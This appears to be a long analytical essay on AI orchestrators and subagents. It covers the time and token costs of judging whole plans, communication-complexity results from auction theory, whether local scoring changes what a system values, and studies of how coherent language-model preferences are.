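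As with the benchmarks for trained orchestrators, success rates can't show how a system values plans. An orchestrator could complete the survey by accepting every record that has all its fields, if the records happen not to conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure with the teaching assistants doesn't prove that it valued each document separately, because it may still have cared about the whole result but believed a bad summary.

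The orchestrator's decisions during the task are better evidence of how it judges the work than whether the task succeeds. If a file passes its own tests but the orchestrator sends it back because it doesn't fit the other files, the orchestrator is judging the whole, even if it later runs out of steps and fails the task.

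## What does it cost an orchestrator to keep judging the whole plan?

Judging the whole plan takes an orchestrator time and tokens, as when it sends back a working file because it doesn't fit the others. How much it takes depends largely on when the orchestrator does it. It can check the assembled plan at the end, choose among several versions of each part, review drafts between rounds of work, or keep a record of decisions that every subagent reads.

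The earlier program for saving and loading data is a convenient test of all four. The program is worth nothing if its two halves use different formats. Once format A turns out to be flawed, the program is worth 4 if both halves use A and 8 if both use B.

### A final check

The arrangement with the least overhead is to let the subagents work alone, assemble their results, and accept or reject the whole. The orchestrator evaluates only one plan, and the subagents exchange no messages. If one half uses A and the other uses B, a test that runs both halves together will catch the mismatch. The orchestrator then rejects the program and has nothing usable, even though a program worth 8 was possible. If both halves use A, it may accept a program worth 4, because that is better than nothing.

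*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with many cases of this kind. It gives two coding agents separate requests that affect the same code. In its 85 "contradictory" tasks, each request has a solution that passes its own tests, but the two solutions fail when combined, and a third solution satisfies both requests. In a simplified example, two new features each take the same argument position in a function, and the joint solution gives each feature its own parameter. A final check would correctly reject the combined code, but it wouldn't produce the third solution.

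The orchestrator also learns late whether the whole plan works. When tests run a whole program, none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that agents with subagents wrote this file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for agents working alone.

Sometimes an orchestrator runs out of time to check the combined work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported by the deadline, so the agent never ran the joint tests it had planned. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. An orchestrator that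 relies on a final check has to reserve time for it and for any repairs.

### Several candidates for each part

An orchestrator can ask for more than one version of each part and then choose the best combination. If each subagent supplies its half in both formats, the orchestrator can compare four programs and pick the one that uses B throughout. It has to keep the alternatives until it can compare whole plans. Wu and Lu's DEORCH instead chooses among answers one subtask at a time.

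Producing several versions of each part adds little waiting time if they all run at once, but it multiplies the work. Three versions of each of four parts take 12 pieces of work instead of four, and they can be combined in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways. If the plan's value depends only on how well each part fits the next, the orchestrator needs just 27 tests, because there are three neighbouring pairs with nine combinations each. It can use that shortcut only if it knows which parts affect each other.

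The versions also have to differ in the right way. Suppose the subagents choose formats for themselves, and each version has a 20 per cent chance of using format B. If each subagent writes three versions, the chance that a given subagent includes at least one in B is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, and the chance that both do is only 24 per cent. If the orchestrator instead asks for one version in each format, two versions from each subagent are enough. So joint choice works well for interactions that the orchestrator anticipated, but depends on chance for the rest. In the contradictory tasks, extra versions would probably help little, because neither agent knows about the other's request.

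There is more experimental evidence on how much compute extra work uses than on how much it helps to choose the parts of a plan together. Li and colleagues compared 2,124 runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with parallel subagents switched on or off. With subagents on, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and the share of tasks they solved changed by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points. Subagents helped when they did complementary work, tried alternative solutions, or independently checked the main agent's code. Trying alternatives is a form of selection, but the study didn't isolate the effect of choosing versions of different parts together.

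### Rounds of work with a joint review

In the third arrangement, the orchestrator collects drafts, compares them and sends some back with new instructions. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes such an orchestrator, which sets an intermediate goal, runs the independent subtasks in parallel, integrates their results and then decides whether to start another round.

At the first review, the subagent writing the saving code reports the problem with format A. The orchestrator can then tell both subagents to switch to B. A review can catch interactions that nobody foresaw if they show up in the drafts or the reports. It misses interactions that appear only once later parts exist, and anything the reports leave out.

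With four subagents, the orchestrator has to read four reports and write up to four new briefs each round. It also has to read enough of each draft to notice a clash, which uses more tokens than reading summaries. The next round can't start until the slowest subagent has finished.

In one of Mediratta and colleagues' comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8, working alone with both requests, solved 62 per cent of the contradictory tasks. It solved 98 per cent when it could also run the benchmark's tests and fix its mistakes. This wasn't a review between subagents, and few orchestrators have such good tests, but the large gain suggests what feedback on the whole can achieve. A joint check is much more useful if it leads to a repair than if it leads only to a rejection.

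### A shared record

The fourth arrangement is a shared record, meant to prevent clashes while the subagents are still working. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, describes several forms. One is a "blackboard" that every agent can read and update. Another is a pool of documents in which each agent sees only the types relevant to its role.

If the first subagent records that it is switching to B, the second can follow before it has written much code. The record doesn't help if both choose a format at the same time, or if the first never mentions its choice because it seems too obvious. Even after reading about the problem with A, a subagent may keep A because switching alone would break the program.

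The cost depends on how often the subagents read the record. Suppose ten subagents each call the model 50 times, and every call includes a 20,000-token record. That adds 10 million input tokens. At the list prices that Lyu, Yin and Zhang give for GPT-5.6 Sol, these tokens cost 40 dollars, or 4 dollars if the provider caches the record, meaning that it reuses a stored copy. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies rereading shared text as the main recurring cost of its own system, and cites earlier work in which caching cut token costs by up to 80 per cent. But caching covers only unchanged text at the start of the input, so it saves less when agents keep rewriting the record.

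Including everything in the record also loses the savings from separate contexts. Park and colleagues put these savings at 2 per cent of the cost in the shortest tasks and 30 per cent in the longest.

Agents also make poor use of what they can read, which is a bigger problem. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel, each unaware of the other, solved 16 per cent of the contradictory tasks. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 19 per cent. Letting these models exchange messages raised the average to 24 per cent but used 1.32 times as many tokens, and a synchronised version reached 27 per cent with 1.55 times as many. A single agent given both requests solved 60 per cent. Mediratta and colleagues found that the agents usually discussed the right topics but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

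*CooperBench* (2026) similarly found that messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't make agents more successful. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, and agents that plan early may also be better in other ways.

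Mediratta and colleagues' parallel agents worked for separate people and had no orchestrator above them. An orchestrator that knew both requests could settle the conflict before the agents started, so these results are evidence about the channel more than about delegation in general.

### When does the time advantage disappear?

Suppose a task has four parts that take 10 minutes each, and a joint check, choice or review takes 3 minutes. Suppose also that the orchestrator spends 2 minutes writing the shared record and each subagent spends 1 minute reading it. Agent-minutes, the total time all the agents spend working, are a rough guide to token use.

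| Arrangement | Elapsed minutes | Agent-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the parts in sequence | 40 | 40 |
| Four subagents, no joint judgement | 10 | 40 |
| Final check, plan accepted | 13 | 43 |
| Three versions of each part, joint choice | 13 | 123 |
| Joint review, one part redone | 10 + 3 + 10 = 23 | 53 |
| Shared record | 13 | 46 |

With a joint review and one repair, the orchestrator finishes in 23 minutes, 17 minutes sooner than a single agent, but uses about a third more agent-minutes. If it redid all four parts, the total would still be 23 minutes because they run in parallel, but it would use 83 agent-minutes.

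Each further review and repair adds 13 minutes. Two repairs bring the total to 36 minutes and three bring it to 49, so with three the single agent would have finished first. Even one repair removes the time saving if the review takes 20 minutes, or if the task has only two parts, which one agent could do in 20 minutes. When the parts are uneven, the saving also depends on which one is redone. If one part takes 25 minutes and the other three take 5 each, a single agent still needs 40 minutes. Redoing a short part gives 25 + 3 + 5 = 33 minutes, but redoing the long one gives 53.

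These comparisons assume that the single agent avoids the clash because it can see its earlier work. If it also had to redo a part, it would take 50 minutes.

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, turn this kind of comparison into a rule for real tasks. Working in parallel is faster only if

slowest part + rediscovery + alignment < sum of all the parts.

Rediscovery is the time subagents spend working out what the orchestrator already knows, and alignment is the time it takes to make their results fit together. The orchestrator has to estimate both before the work starts, but language models are bad at predicting time. The rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.16, compared with 0.77 for predictions of how many tokens a part would need, so Lin and colleagues use tokens instead.

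Their system copies the orchestrator's whole conversation to each subagent, which should make rediscovery negligible. It runs a group of parts in parallel only if their combined time is more than 1.9 times the estimated time for running them in parallel. In the four-part example, if the orchestrator expects only the 3-minute review, the ratio is 40/13 = 3.1, so it would delegate. If it also expected a repair, the ratio would be 40/23 = 1.7, and it would work in sequence even though delegating would be faster. The margin protects against bad estimates, but the system misses some chances to save time.

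One of their tests was to write a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. Writing the chapters in parallel and the appendices in sequence produced 45 to 51 words per second. Writing the appendices in parallel as well reduced the rate to between 34 and 41.

### How much do the subagents have to report?

A joint judgement also requires information that may be spread among the subagents. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, worked out how much communication this can take. They consider L items to divide among several agents. For an orchestrator, an item might be a machine, a data set or the exclusive right to edit a file. They make four main assumptions:

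- Only the agent itself knows what each bundle of items is worth to it.
- The agents follow the procedure truthfully.
- An agent's value depends only on its own bundle, not on what the others get.
- The best division is the one with the highest sum of values.

Items within a bundle may interact in any way, as long as an extra item never makes the bundle worse. For example, a machine may be useless without a certain data set. With L items, there are 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles, so a full description of one agent's valuation takes that many numbers. Nisan and Segal prove that no procedure can always find the best division using fewer numbers.

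The reason is easiest to see with two agents. Let v(S) be the value of bundle S to the first agent. Suppose the second agent values any bundle at exactly what the first would lose if it held everything and gave that bundle up. Then every division has the same total value, v(all).

Now take a different valuation w and its mirror image, and suppose that the agents exchange exactly the same messages in both cases. Each agent knows only its own valuation and the messages so far, so the same exchange would also take place if the first agent had v and the second had the mirror image of w. In that mixed case, giving S to the first agent and the rest to the second is worth

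v(S) + w(all) − w(S).

The procedure must therefore choose the S for which v(S) − w(S) is highest. If the first agent has w and the second has the mirror image of v, it must choose the S for which v(S) − w(S) is lowest. Identical messages lead to the same choice of S, which can be right in both cases only if v(S) − w(S) is the same for every bundle. The empty bundle is worth zero under both valuations, so v and w must be identical. Every possible valuation therefore needs its own exchange of messages, so the messages must carry as much information as the valuation itself.

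Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two agents, giving all the items to the one that values the full set more always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the agents may have to exchange about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take a typist 164 years.

Restrictions on how the items interact can make an enormous difference:

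| What everyone knows about the items | Communication that finds the best division | Communication for a cheaper approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the assumptions above | At least 2^L − 1 numbers | Still exponential for more than half of the best total, with two agents |
| Each item adds less as the bundle grows | Still exponential in L | One number per agent and item guarantees half |
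| A higher price for one item never reduces demand for another | L prices can confirm it | A procedure that grows only polynomially gets as close as desired |
| All items are identical | At least L numbers | For a given accuracy, grows only with the logarithm of L |

For 40 items, the difference between the first and third rows is about 1.1 trillion prices against 40.

Nisan and Segal also show that proving a division is the best can require just as much communication, even for someone who already knows the answer. But valuing one proposed division takes only one number from each agent. A final check takes little communication because it only has to determine whether a plan is good enough, without comparing it with every alternative.

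### Does a shared goal reduce the communication?

Sharing a goal doesn't remove this burden, because Nisan and Segal already assume that agents report truthfully, and the burden comes from how much they have to report. But if subagents really do want the best plan, the orchestrator doesn't need extra communication to prevent lies. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that making honesty each agent's best policy, whatever the others do, can raise the communication required from polynomial to exponential, even in the favourable case of the third row.

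The theorem assumes that agents don't care about each other's bundles, which fits many plans badly. Items can interact within one agent's bundle, but agents affect each other only by competing for items, whereas the two halves of the program affect each other directly. But an orchestrator that has to handle every kind of interaction also has to handle the theorem's cases, so its worst case can't be easier. The result also doesn't depend entirely on adding up values. Segal extended it to a large class of other rules for choosing among alternatives, where the agents still have to find, for each agent, a set of options in which the chosen alternative is best for that agent.

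Typical tasks may be much easier than the worst case, although Nisan and Segal construct probability distributions for which even the average amount of communication is exponential. Subagents may also have little private information, since they are often copies of one model and the orchestrator can usually read the files they worked on. The difficulty then shifts from communication to computation, which Nisan and Segal consider less of an obstacle in practice. They report that programs could already find the best division for hundreds of items.

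When information really is private, several short exchanges can require much less communication than one long report. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017) describes markets in which single-round procedures need vastly more communication than multi-round ones. The number of rounds needed for an approximately efficient result grows only with the logarithm of the market's size, though the shortfall from full efficiency can also grow slowly with the market. The same reasoning applies to delegation, since after one round a subagent can leave out everything about plans that are no longer in contention.

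### Which tasks allow speed, economy and joint judgement together?

If the parts barely interact, an orchestrator can have all three. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent splits a long document into chunks and has subagents answer narrow questions about each chunk. A subagent with 4 billion parameters was enough, and one with 9 billion did little better. The lead agent still combines the answers, but it doesn't have to negotiate between the subagents. A final check is usually enough for such tasks, and generating three candidates for every part would mostly waste tokens.

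Many interactions are manageable if the orchestrator can predict them. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares ways to divide programming work. Splitting it file by file raised the average cost by 60 per cent over sequential work without improving quality. Its own system, Co-Coder, puts closely connected files in the same group and uses a shared task list to tell agents when the files they depend on are ready. On one task with 375 tests, the results were:

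| Method | Tests passed | Time compared with sequential work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 59.0 | 100% | $1.80 |
| Split file by file | 46.7 | 51% | $2.37 |
| Co-Coder | 74.7 | 40% | $0.87 |

All three methods failed most of the tests, but only Co-Coder improved quality, time and cost together.

Lin and colleagues had the orchestrator write down shared names, interfaces and formats before the subagents started. Without this step, output on four tasks fell from 42.9 to 32.6 words per second. Over all nine tasks, the full system was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code and scored slightly higher on quality, at 98.2 per cent against 97.1. They designed the tasks and used another model to grade the results, so an independent test would be useful.

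The order of work can also reflect known interactions. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), people tell a planner which parts of the code each agent will change. The planner keeps simultaneous changes from overlapping and merges code before anything that depends on it. This raised clean integrations from one in nine to nine in nine. However, the benchmark comes with the planner it tests, and working out each agent's changes automatically is still an open problem.

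Joint judgement takes the most work when interactions are both numerous and unforeseen. The orchestrator can't write conventions for them or ask for the right candidates, and a final check may reveal only that the parts don't fit. A review between rounds can find the problems, but in the four-part example, three repairs made delegation slower than using one agent. A single agent that sees everything is often the better choice for the most tightly connected work, and the orchestrator can delegate the rest.

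An orchestrator may not know at the start which kind of task it has. It could ask the subagents to spend their first 2 minutes listing choices that might affect the other parts, then review the lists for 3 minutes before they continue. In the four-part example, this would take 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 minutes if the first 2 minutes count towards each part. A clash found this early would take almost no time to fix, but one found after the parts were complete would add at least 10 minutes. If the lists contained many choices that affect several parts, the orchestrator could still give the whole task to one agent and finish in 45 minutes instead of 40.

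## Would separate scoring change what the agent as a whole values?

Joint judgement takes time and tokens, so developers always have a reason to skip it. If they often do, their systems might not only duplicate a few searches but also come to value plans part by part, even when they could consider the whole.

In the search for the fault, a subagent's local score ranks module A above module B. The orchestrator ranks whole plans, and may well put one search of each module first. An observer who sees only the system's behaviour sees two searches of A, and may infer that the system prefers that plan. Offering the orchestrator all four plans would test this. If it picks one search of each module, separate scoring has changed what the system does, and so the ranking an observer would infer, but not what the orchestrator values.

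Behaviour alone is weak evidence of values, because an observer can fit a utility function to almost anything. The philosopher Adam Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences look cyclic, but the trades also fit an agent that wants a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. Similarly, a system that searches A twice maximises utility if its utility function counts searches of the most likely module. We need further evidence to show that a system values something, such as what the orchestrator chooses when it sees whole plans.

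### How local scores could spread

Developers might keep the systems whose goals divide easily. In the earlier four-part example, a system without a joint review needs 10 minutes per task, while one with a review needs 13, or 23 if it has a part redone. Suppose that an unrepaired clash ruins the result. If p is the share of tasks with a clash, the system that never reviews completes more tasks per minute when

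(1 − p)/10 > 1/(13 + 10p),

which holds as long as p is below about 42 per cent. On a benchmark of mostly independent parts, selection would therefore favour a system that ignores interactions. But it wouldn't necessarily favour one that values parts separately, since a system that can judge whole plans and has learned to skip the review does just as well.

Training on local scores could also generalise. One model often fills both roles, as in SERA, and a model trained over thousands of attempts to maximise the score for one part might later treat whole plans the same way. Or it might learn only to carry out a brief when it receives one.

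*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) discusses an experiment that offers indirect evidence. Han and colleagues trained a small model in a text-based maze, rewarding it for reaching one kind of tile and penalising it for reaching another. Afterwards, an internal direction that separated the two outcomes also tracked whether the model answered unrelated questions correctly, including mathematics problems, so a narrow reward had become linked to a general sign of success. However, pushing activity along this direction had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, and Han and colleagues concluded that training had linked the maze to something already in the model. If scoring subtasks separately works similarly, a model could come to represent a finished subtask as a success without changing how it ranks whole plans.

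Orchestrators might also come to prefer plans that are easy to divide among subagents. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and takes a single agent 40 minutes, while another is worth 9 and takes a team 13 minutes. Choosing the second plan is reasonable when the user is in a hurry. That choice would suggest changed values only if the orchestrator still made it when both plans took equally long and cost the same. This preference seems most likely to develop when developers reward delegation itself, as Moonshot did in the early stages of training K2.5.

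Finally, designers can replace a joint standard with a checklist, which requires no change in any model. If the checklist items are "saves the data" and "loads the data", a program whose two halves use different formats gets full marks. A third item, that the program can load a file it has saved, would catch the mismatch, so a checklist misses only the interactions that nobody wrote down. This seems the most likely of the four developments, because checklists are easy to write and Ding and colleagues' return contract already works much like one. It is also the easiest to reverse, unless developers then train the orchestrator to score well on the checklist.

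### Who notices the losses?

Users generally care about the finished program, and a developer who wants to keep them has to care about it too. This changes the comparison between the two systems. If delivering a ruined result does as much harm as a good result does good, the system that never reviews comes out ahead only when

(1 − 2p)/10 > 1/(13 + 10p),

or when fewer than about 16 per cent of tasks contain a clash. A developer whose model does worse when it can delegate, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Ding and colleagues' office tasks, also has an obvious reason to find out why.

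But users can only complain about losses they notice. They will notice if a program crashes because its halves don't match, but a user whose program works in format A, and is worth 4, may never learn that format B would have made it worth 8. Similarly, when two subagents both search module A and find nothing, the user may think the fault was hard to find. Rewarding the finished result should therefore correct clashes better than missed opportunities, unless developers compare the result with what another plan would have achieved.

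### Bales on exploitation

Bales criticises a more general version of the argument that competition will remove such losses. The argument is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, and that being exploitable makes a system less capable. If so, highly capable AI will avoid exploitation, which means behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

Bales begins with company boards, which face fierce competition and yet often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three options in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are transitive, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bales infers from the survival of boards that these cycles rarely do them much harm or that majority voting has benefits that make up for the harm. He also suggests that intelligence might make coherence harder, because an agent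 that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

Next, he argues that immunity to exploitation matters less than it seems. Hypothetical exploitation does no harm, and a real exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Even then, the exploiter might find it easier to lie, make threats or use better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

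Immunity also has costs:

- Developers could have spent the same effort on something else, such as making the system better at finance.
- Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes a great many possible states of the world. Coarser descriptions and approximations make it easier, but they lose detail or accuracy.
- An AI that is designing its successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A transitive successor must lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which its designer regards as paying for something worse.

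Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that development may push AI towards approximate coherence, especially in situations that it is likely to face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

Boards of directors are his least convincing evidence. They vote on a limited number of questions and can notice when they are going in circles, whereas an orchestrator may hand out thousands of assignments a day without anyone watching. His point about hypothetical exploitation does apply well to some kinds of delegation, since a coding agent seldom meets anyone who would exploit it through a series of bets.

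Searching the same module twice, by contrast, wastes effort even when no one is exploiting the agent. Bales acknowledges in a note that events alone can lead an agent through a bad series of choices, but he says this justifies only a limited immunity, covering the cases likely to arise naturally. In delegated work, such cases arise all the time. Developers should therefore feel more pressure to fix them than Bales's argument about exploiters would suggest, though they will probably fix mismatched file formats long before interactions that are rare or do little harm.

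This pressure also doesn't favour separate valuation. An agent can escape Rabin and Weizsäcker's dominated choices by considering its decisions together, without changing its preferences. Retraining an orchestrator to be satisfied with two good halves of a program would make the system more consistent, but the user's program still wouldn't run. An orchestrator that cares about working programs would object for the same reason as the AI designing its successor, because its retrained self would spend computing time on things the orchestrator now considers worthless.

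### Are language models' preferences coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, made it choose, and repeated each question with the order reversed. They then gave each outcome a utility in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

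P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below the number in brackets. If one set of means and variances predicts most of the choices, the preferences are fairly coherent.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. More capable models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This trend conflicts with Bales's suggestion that intelligence might reduce coherence, at least for preferences that models state when asked.

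In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues described situations that led to good or bad endings with different probabilities. Larger models increasingly valued a situation according to its likely endings, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. A similar experiment could test whether an orchestrator that prefers divisible plans still prefers them when dividing the work no longer leads to anything better.

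Later studies confirm that stated preferences are coherent but raise doubts about how much they reveal about behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fit, but the paper found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has models choose between real tasks instead of described outcomes, and cites earlier work that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

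The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, which shares several researchers with *Utility Engineering*, applies the same method to conversations. The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. According to Williams, the answers of 56 models were again reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models. But Williams objects that coherent answers don't establish pleasure or pain, because they could also express preferences, judgements about what is valuable, or role-play. The last two possibilities are also a problem for *Utility Engineering*. A model might give very coherent answers because it consistently answers as a helpful assistant would, even if what it pursues is not coherent.

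Models are less consistent when they put numbers on someone else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other. The models' answers were so far from satisfying this that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. An orchestrator that asked a model what each part of a plan was worth to the user could therefore get different prices depending on how it asked.

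### Could these tests detect package valuation?

Suppose a researcher asks two agents about single searches. One agent follows the package principle and the other judges plans as a whole, but both prefer searching module A to searching module B, and searching B to not searching at all. Their answers differ only when the researcher asks about combinations. The first agent prefers two searches of A to one search of each module, and the second prefers one search of each. The researcher can't detect this difference by comparing separate outcomes, however many pairs they test.

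Pairwise choices can be used to test for a valuation that isn't separable across parts, because each option can be a whole plan. A researcher can adapt the earlier test for subagents by asking twice which module to search, changing only where another subagent is already looking.

Testing for additivity takes more questions. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) considers preferences that never reverse when the same outcome is added to both options, and constructs a scale on which the values of unrelated outcomes add up. This scale depends on how outcomes combine, not on choices between lotteries. A model can therefore pass every lottery test in *Utility Engineering* without revealing whether it values plans additively. The man at the bus stop would pass too, since he satisfies all four axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models on those axioms, has the same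 limitation.

One experiment by Mazeika and colleagues does come close to the question. They asked about different quantities of the same good and found that

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

often fitted very well, where N is the number of units and a and b are constants for that good. On this curve, going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 20, so later units count for less, contrary to the package principle. But the scale comes partly from how reliably a model tells two options apart. A model that valued every unit equally, but compared large numbers less precisely, might make much the same choices. And quantities of one good can't show whether two different goods are worth more together.

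Tests from consumer economics are better suited to this, because each choice is a bundle that the agent buys at given prices within a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out the standard condition. Roughly, if an agent chooses one bundle when it could afford another, it shouldn't choose the second at prices that make the first cheaper. Choices fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy a version of this condition that also covers longer chains of choices. Additive and non-additive agents can both pass, so the bundles an agent chooses are more informative here than whether it passes. Suppose left gloves cost 1, right gloves cost 3, and the budget is 4. An agent that values all gloves equally and adds up their values buys four left gloves, while an agent that wants to wear them buys one of each.

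According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), language models look rational in some narrow domains of this research and fragile in others. The survey also notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. When several subagents each spend their own budget, the system as a whole may fail the test for consistent preferences even if the orchestrator's own preferences are perfectly consistent.

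Researchers can easily ask language models about bundles. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), a model compares sets of university courses on a student's behalf, taking account of courses that complement or replace each other. Having a small Llama model reason step by step raised its share of correct comparisons from 59 per cent to over 70. In one sample answer, where the bundles were close, the model used a checklist that included interactions between courses and counted the points on which each bundle was ahead.

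None of these studies tests whether delegation changes how a system ranks whole plans, and there seems to be no direct test elsewhere. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) does use isolated instances, with no communication or shared memory. It gave 82 models a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict, and found that switching between equivalent wordings could change their decisions, though some model families were far more susceptible than others. Two subagents might therefore choose differently just because their briefs are worded differently. But the study had no orchestrator, and it didn't ask any model to rank the combined results.

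A direct test could train two copies of one model on the same divided tasks, rewarding one copy by local scores and the other by the finished result. Both copies would then be shown the combined results of whole plans in a field neither had trained on, and asked to choose between the plans. If only the locally trained copy preferred two searches of module A to one search of each module, local scoring would have changed what it values. If both copies preferred one search of each module, but the locally trained copy still sent two subagents to A when it ran the task, its training would have changed how it delegates but not how it ranks plans.
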